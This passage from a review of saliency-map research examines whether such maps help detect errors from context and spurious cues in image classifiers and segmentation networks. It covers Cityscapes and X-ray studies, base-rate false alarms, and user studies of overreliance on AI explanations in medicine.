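The method also detects only context that supports the chosen class, which limits its use on natural adversarial examples. When the planted texture appeared behind a different digit and lowered that digit's score, the map did not show it. A sheep map would likewise omit a background that stops a model from recognising a sheep, although a map for the wrong class might reveal it.

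### Riders, bicycles and a cow on the road

Context can be legitimate evidence in segmentation. Cityscapes has separate classes for "rider" and "person", and the distinction depends partly on whether the person is on a bicycle or motorcycle. A model that used only the pixels inside the person's outline would have trouble telling a cyclist from a pedestrian.

Hoyer and colleagues computed context maps for a DeepLabv3+ network on the 500 Cityscapes validation images and added up the saliency on each kind of surrounding object. Bicycles received 22% of the saliency for correctly labelled riders but 10% for riders mislabelled "person", while the share on buildings rose from 11% to 24%. Here the error goes with less saliency on a relevant object outside the outline, the reverse of what the rule predicts.

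They compare objects with the same true class, but a user sees only the prediction. Grouping their figures by predicted class gives a better idea of what a user could learn from the maps:

| Predicted class | True class | Saliency on bicycles | Saliency on cars | Saliency on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 7% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 18% | 4% | 13% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 9% | 22% |
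| Person | Rider | 10% | 5% | 24% |
| Person | Car | 1% | 28% | 14% |
| Motorcycle | Motorcycle | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Motorcycle | Bicycle | 27% | 1% | 11% |
| Motorcycle | Car | 6% | 17% | 7% |

The share of saliency on bicycles was similar for correct and false rider predictions, at 22% and 18%. The difference was larger for motorcycle predictions, with 27% on bicycles when the object was really a bicycle and 4% when it was a motorcycle. Some of that 27% may lie on the mislabelled bicycle itself, because the target region covered only the mislabelled pixels and the rest of the object counted as context.

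Each row of the table shows how the context saliency was distributed, so it doesn't show whether wrong predictions used more context than right ones. The researchers left out objects with empty maps, so the table also can't show how often the network needed context at all. The figures are also averages, sometimes over few images. In the researchers' related count of predictions by class, only 39 images had a usable map for "rider" and 16 for "motorcycle".

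Individual examples show that context can cause an error. In one street photograph, the network labelled a pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms "rider" and the rest of the body "person". The map for the "rider" part highlighted the pedestrian's arms and the handles of a stroller, which resemble a bicycle's handlebars.

In another example, from COCO, a segmentation network labelled a cow on a road "horse", and the saliency map highlighted part of the surroundings. When the researchers removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly, which confirmed that the context had caused the error. The photograph was unaltered and the error was serious, so this comes close to a direct case of a natural adversarial example with an informative saliency map, but it is one picture that the researchers chose as an illustration.

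### Better maps without better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that training a model to focus on the right region would improve both its saliency maps and its predictions on new data, but they did not find this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Both should have improved if off-object saliency reflected a harmful reliance on shortcuts.

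The first experiment used artificial images in which a network had to tell one cross from two. During training, a small box in a corner also indicated the answer, but in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network relied on the box and got every test image wrong. Methods that discouraged the network from using anything outside the crosses moved the saliency away from the box and improved the predictions, so the rule worked well here.

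They then used chest X-rays. For an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. For pneumonia, the direction from which the X-ray was taken played the same role. A network that had learned to recognise the hospital or the direction would therefore do badly on the test. The table shows the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the overlap between gradient maps and the marked region:

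| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Training on masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

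ActDiff trains the network to respond the same way to an image whether or not the area outside the marked region is scrambled. It gave the best pneumonia predictions, raising the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between saliency and the marked region fell slightly. GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the region, gave the best overlap on pneumonia but predicted no better than chance. On the heart task, training on masked images gave the highest AUC and one of the lowest overlaps.

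Across all their X-ray models, Viviano and colleagues found no evidence that better maps went with better generalisation, though two of their comparisons offer slight evidence that they do. When they removed the link between disease and hospital, an ordinary network's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.93 and its overlap from 0.40 to 0.48. The pneumonia network also improved on both measures when they removed the link with direction.

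The marked regions were crude. On the heart task, the region was a circle that excluded only the edges of the X-ray, so a network could use a misleading feature inside it and still score well. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a filter learned inside the region can respond to similar patterns outside it. They caution that their samples were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large.

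The study compares whole models, but the rule is about single predictions by one model. The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues comes closer to testing the rule, and in that study the maps barely improved an error detector.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A viewer who sees snow highlighted behind a wolf recognises the problem because snow is visible and plainly not part of a wolf. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where nobody knows which cue to look for. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

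To confirm that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if over 85% of these images switched to the class linked with the cue. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue and class. This check does not use saliency maps, so they knew which networks relied on the cue before looking at any explanation.

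Saliency maps could reveal a known spurious cue when it was a tag or stripes, but they worked less well for blur. Without images that contained the cue, the maps could not reliably separate networks that relied on it from normal ones. They could also wrongly suggest that a normal network depended on a cue. Saliency outside the object may therefore not mean that the network made an error, or even that it relied on the background.

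To confirm that a network uses a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the saliency map on an image that contains the cue, for the class the cue supports. If a network labels a sheep "dog" because of sand, the map to compute is the one for "dog".

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares different types of explanation on a common scale and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some may be effective even when the spurious cue is unknown. But even if maps contain traces of such a cue, a user still has to recognise them in the map of a single photograph.

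Another way to find cues is to guess them and test the model directly. *SpurLens* (2025) does this for multimodal language models, which take both images and text. It used GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then compared how well a model recognised the object with and without each cue. For tench, a freshwater fish, the gap was largest for reeds in both Llama 3.2 (22.0 percentage points) and GPT-4o-mini (5.3). The same background can therefore affect one model much more than another. The approach needs no saliency map, but it can only find cues that GPT-4 suggests.

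### How rare errors produce false alarms

Even if off-object saliency were much more common on errors than on correct predictions, most alarms could still be false. The following counts are invented. Suppose a model labels 1,000 objects and gets 50 wrong. The saliency is mostly outside the object for 80% of the wrong predictions and 30% of the right ones:

| Invented counts | Saliency mostly outside | Saliency mostly inside | Total |
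|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right predictions | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

The rule catches 40 of the 50 errors but raises 325 alarms, so only 12.3% of the alarms mark an error. It is still informative, since only 1.5% of the predictions without an alarm are wrong.

If e is the share of predictions that are wrong, t the share of errors that trigger an alarm, and f the share of right predictions that do so, the share of alarms that are real is

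et / (et + (1 − e)f)

With t at 80% and f at 30%, the result depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Alarms per 1,000 predictions | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 305 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 325 | 12.3% |
| 20% | 400 | 40.0% |
| 50% | 550 | 72.7% |

Most of the rule's alarms would be real in a collection with as many errors as correct predictions, but on everyday images with a 1% error rate, about 97 out of 100 alarms would be false.

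For half of the alarms to be real at a 5% error rate, f would have to fall from 30% to about 4.2%. That is unlikely for classes such as skis or riders, whose surroundings regularly help a model predict them correctly. A developer could measure f for each predicted class on correctly labelled images and raise an alarm only when a map is unusual for that class. A rider's map that highlights a bicycle would then pass, but the Cityscapes figures suggest that many false rider predictions would pass too.

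## Whether saliency maps help people notice the errors

A person reading a saliency map can check whether the highlights fall outside the object. They can also compare what the map highlights with what they know about the object, and doubt the model's answer if the two don't fit. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether this works on photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

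### Guessing what the model will answer

Folke and colleagues chose 30 of the 200 ImageNet-A categories, ranging from some that a ResNet-50 handles well to some it handles badly. For each category they picked an ordinary ImageNet photograph the model got right, an ordinary one it got wrong, and an ImageNet-A photograph it got wrong. They had to drop one of the 90 photographs, which left 89 trials.

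In each trial, participants saw a photograph and two labels, and chose the label they thought the model would give. When the model was wrong, the labels were its answer and the true class, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for one ImageNet-A photograph. When the model was right, the labels were the correct class and the class the model most often confuses with it. A participant who assumed the model is always right would score 100% on the photographs it got right and 0% on its errors. Guessing at random would average 50% on both.

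The researchers randomly split the 160 participants into four groups of 40. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got example photographs, and one got both. The examples were four photographs, two from each category. The researchers chose them so that a simplified version of the model, trained on only those four, gave the original model's answer a probability above 80%.

The saliency maps explained the class that the model had predicted, whether or not it was correct. To make one, the researchers generated 1,000 random masks m_i, smooth patterns that each hide most of the picture. They applied every mask to the photograph and recorded the probability Q_i that ResNet-50 gave to the predicted class. The map is the average of the masks, weighted by those probabilities:

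S = Σ_i m_i Q_i / Σ_i Q_i

Suppose there were only two masks, one showing only the accordion's bellows and the other only the wall behind. If the model gives "breastplate" a probability of 0.6 with the first mask and 0.2 with the second, the bellows score 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the wall 0.25. The method closely resembles RISE, and its maps share the drawbacks of others made by covering parts of the image.

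### From coefficients to percentages

Folke and colleagues report their results as the coefficients of a logistic regression. Each condition adds an amount to a total z, and the probability that a participant predicts the model's answer correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an ImageNet-A photograph without any explanation, z is −1.06. Saliency maps add 1.01 and examples add 0.46. When participants have both, there is a further change of −0.53, because the two benefits do not simply add up:

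- No explanation: z = −1.06, so p = 1/(1 + 2.89) = 0.26
- Saliency maps: z = −1.06 + 1.01 = −0.05, so p = 0.49
- Examples: z = −1.06 + 0.46 = −0.60, so p = 0.35
- Both: z = −1.06 + 1.01 + 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.12, so p = 0.47

Photographs that the model gets right add 4.64, so without an explanation z is 3.58 and p is 0.97. Saliency maps change z by 1.01 − 1.71 on these photographs, which gives 2.88, or a probability of 0.95. The same steps give the rest of the table:

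| Photograph | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, model wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, model wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, model right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

These are approximate figures for a typical participant and category, since the regression also lets performance vary between participants and between categories.

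Without an explanation, participants expected the model to give the true label on about three quarters of its errors. They could see what was in the picture and assumed that the model could too. Saliency maps made this assumption much less common, but participants still predicted only 49% of the errors correctly, which is no better than chance. The margin of error in the maps' effect puts this figure between about 43% and 55%.

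Folke and colleagues say saliency maps produced about four times as much improvement as examples on ImageNet-A photographs. Their coefficients imply a smaller ratio, with gains of 23 percentage points from maps and 10 from examples.

### Better informed or only more suspicious

Participants who saw maps might have trusted the model less without getting better at telling its errors from its correct answers. The coefficients allow a rough check, because adding an amount to z multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e raised to that amount. With saliency maps, the odds that a participant expected the model to be wrong were 2.7 times as high on ImageNet-A errors, 2.1 times as high on ordinary errors and 2.0 times as high on photographs that the model got right.

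If the maps had only made people more suspicious, the three factors should be about equal. The factors for ordinary errors and correct answers nearly are, so there is little sign that the maps did more than that for ordinary errors. The factor for ImageNet-A is higher than the one for ordinary errors, and the difference is narrowly statistically significant. The maps therefore seem to have given people some useful information about natural adversarial examples, which counts against the claim that they are worthless on such images. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people the strange features that the classifier responds to in these photographs.

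The wrong labels may also have affected the results, since a map may make one wrong label easier to believe than another. The researchers matched the photographs by true class but not by the model's wrong answer. For example, the ordinary accordion came with the label "vacuum".

Examples did worse on this check because they raised suspicion more for correct answers than for ImageNet-A errors. They multiplied the odds that people expected an error by 4.7 for correct answers and by 1.6 for ImageNet-A errors.

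The model was wrong in 59 of the 89 trials, far more often than a useful model would be. Suppose instead that it got 50 of 1,000 photographs wrong, that those 50 were all hard ones like those from ImageNet-A, and that people behaved as they did in the experiment. Without maps, they would foresee about 13 of the 50 errors and wrongly expect an error on 26 of the other photographs. With maps, they would foresee 24 and wrongly expect 51. Their overall accuracy would fall from 93.7% to 92.4%, and it would rise only if more than about 10% of the photographs were hard. The maps could still be worth having if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

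### Whether a more faithful map helps more

Folke and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so their result cannot show that the maps marked what the network used. People might do better with a partly wrong map, or no better with an exactly right one.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this link directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They simulated a classifier that sorts line graphs into two classes by a feature in a known place, so they could control how correct the heatmaps were. The 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 more without feedback.

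Participants predicted less accurately when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only some participants scored well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

Success at prediction is therefore only a rough measure of faithfulness. Folke and colleagues could have found the same 49% with maps that were noticeably wrong, and a failure to help people would not have proved the maps unfaithful. The graphs were also unlike photographs. Baer and colleagues chose them for that reason, since people who recognise the object in a photograph may succeed in spite of a poor map.

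### Judging the model and judging the picture

Predicting a model's answer is different from deciding whether a given answer is right. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments and other user studies of saliency maps and found that this difference strongly affects whether the maps help. They usually helped people judge the model only when its prediction was wrong, and helped people judge the picture only when the prediction was right.

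Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% at least one result with no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, and they do not measure the size of the effects.

Müller lists the study by Folke and colleagues among those in which maps helped people when the model was wrong, though she describes its unaltered images as adversarial attacks. Other studies in the review are less encouraging. Shen and Huang found that maps made people worse at predicting a model's mistakes when these came from similar-looking classes or misleading backgrounds. Backgrounds also cause many of the errors in ImageNet-A, so the benefit of maps may depend on which photographs researchers choose.

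In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), participants did a task closer to checking a model's work, deciding whether a label matched a photograph. The photographs included ones that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, ones it had misclassified, and ones altered by an attack. According to Müller, saliency maps did not help with everyday objects, and they made people worse at judging altered photographs of dogs. She suggests that the maps led participants who did not know the breeds to accept the model's answer.

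Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Müller found it in several studies and notes that people tend to infer that a model is right if its map highlights an informative part of the picture. If a network labels a natural adversarial example showing a fox as "flamingo", a map centred on the fox could make someone more willing to accept that label, even though the map shows only where the evidence is and not how the network used it.

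### Overreliance in medical imaging

Medical images are harder to check than photographs of familiar things such as foxes, and a clinician who is unsure has more reason to defer to the model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who looked for injuries on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged each X-ray alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the model's written diagnosis and its confidence. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

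| Stage | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| After the heatmap | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| After the written diagnosis | 62.6% | 57.5% |

The heatmap did not help when the model was right, and accuracy fell slightly when the model was wrong. The written diagnosis had a much larger effect on the cases the model got right. Students were more easily misled than qualified radiographers. On the model's errors, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% over the three stages, while radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. After seeing a heatmap, students also said more often that they had changed their minds (23.5% against 14.3%).

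When the model was wrong, the fall after participants saw the heatmap was small enough to be chance. Rainey and colleagues do report a significant fall after the heatmap on X-rays that showed an injury. But each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone. They also saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so they had to interpret it without knowing which answer it explained.

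Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about explanations given as text, images or both. Across all the explanations, 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses. This is worrying, but the figure alone doesn't show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is evidence that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but it does not show that the explanations caused the harm, because biased advice would probably mislead people even without them.

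Clinicians can also reject a model because of its maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that the maps for a model that diagnoses muscle disease were too broad and highlighted irrelevant areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. General distrust prevents overreliance, but it doesn't help radiologists tell the model's errors from its correct answers.

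Saliency maps may give even a careful reader little help in spotting errors. The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues had no human viewers, but it shows what would happen if a reader trusted maps that concentrate on the chest. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 57% of the findings that the convolutional network reported were false. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered this to 50%, while keeping the half in which the model was most confident lowered it to 42%. At the hospital where the network was trained, choosing by the maps slightly raised the share of false findings. A doctor who learned which maps to trust at one hospital could therefore misjudge them at another. Concentration on the chest is a crude summary of a map, though, and a radiologist may see more in it.

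### When the predicted mask is already visible

Participants in the experiment by Folke and colleagues did not know the model's answer, and the map helped them guess it. A user of a segmentation model normally sees the answer, because the predicted mask lies over the picture. If the model labels a sheep as a dog, the user can spot the error by comparing the mask's label with the animal. By definition, people label natural adversarial examples correctly, so a user who looks carefully can recognize a wrong mask without a saliency map. The gain from 26% to 49% therefore does not necessarily carry over to segmentation.

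A visible output can still mislead people who find the image hard to read. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged brain scans with and without marks from an AI system. On scans where the system had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without the marks and 23.3% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. The study tested marks on the scan rather than saliency maps, but a predicted mask could have the same effect.

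*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that of a segmentation user. Four experienced oncologists corrected predicted masks of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same masks again, this time with a coloured uncertainty map showing where ten versions of the network disagreed. Like a saliency map, an uncertainty map is an extra picture that a user reads alongside the mask, but it does not show which parts of the image the network used.

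The main change was in the areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels of the prostate masks. The researchers had expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. Three of the four oncologists also worked faster, by a median of 0.7 to 2 minutes per patient. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

Fewer edits are an improvement only if the omitted edits were unnecessary. Many may have been, since the original masks already closely matched the oncologists' corrected versions, with Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99. But the study did not test whether the oncologists overlooked real errors, and they always used the uncertainty map on their second look at each patient. One concern in their comments was that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. A saliency map could have a similar effect if users assume that its dark areas don't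 need checking.

Objects that the model misses entirely are the most serious case, because there is no mask that might look wrong. In a busy street scene, a distant pedestrian labelled "road" is easy to overlook, even for someone who would recognise the pedestrian at once if asked to look there. The usual saliency map doesn't help either, because it is computed over the predicted mask and a missed object has none.

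Saliency maps may be more useful once a person has noticed an error and wants to know its cause or predict which other pictures will cause the same failure. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) uses them earlier, to find the errors. Its interface draws the user's attention to parts of a mask that may be wrong, using saliency maps, the model's uncertainty and disagreement between networks. Because it combines these three signals, better corrections would not show that the saliency maps had helped.

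To measure how much saliency maps help people notice errors, researchers could show three groups the same photographs and predicted masks. One group would get no saliency map, one would get the matching map, and one would get a map from a different photograph. Participants would say whether each mask contains a serious error, and where. Most of the masks should be correct, as they would be in use, and the wrong ones should include both mislabelled and missed objects. If the group with mismatched maps found as many errors as the group with matching maps, any benefit over having no map would come from looking longer or trusting the model less, not from information about the model in the map.
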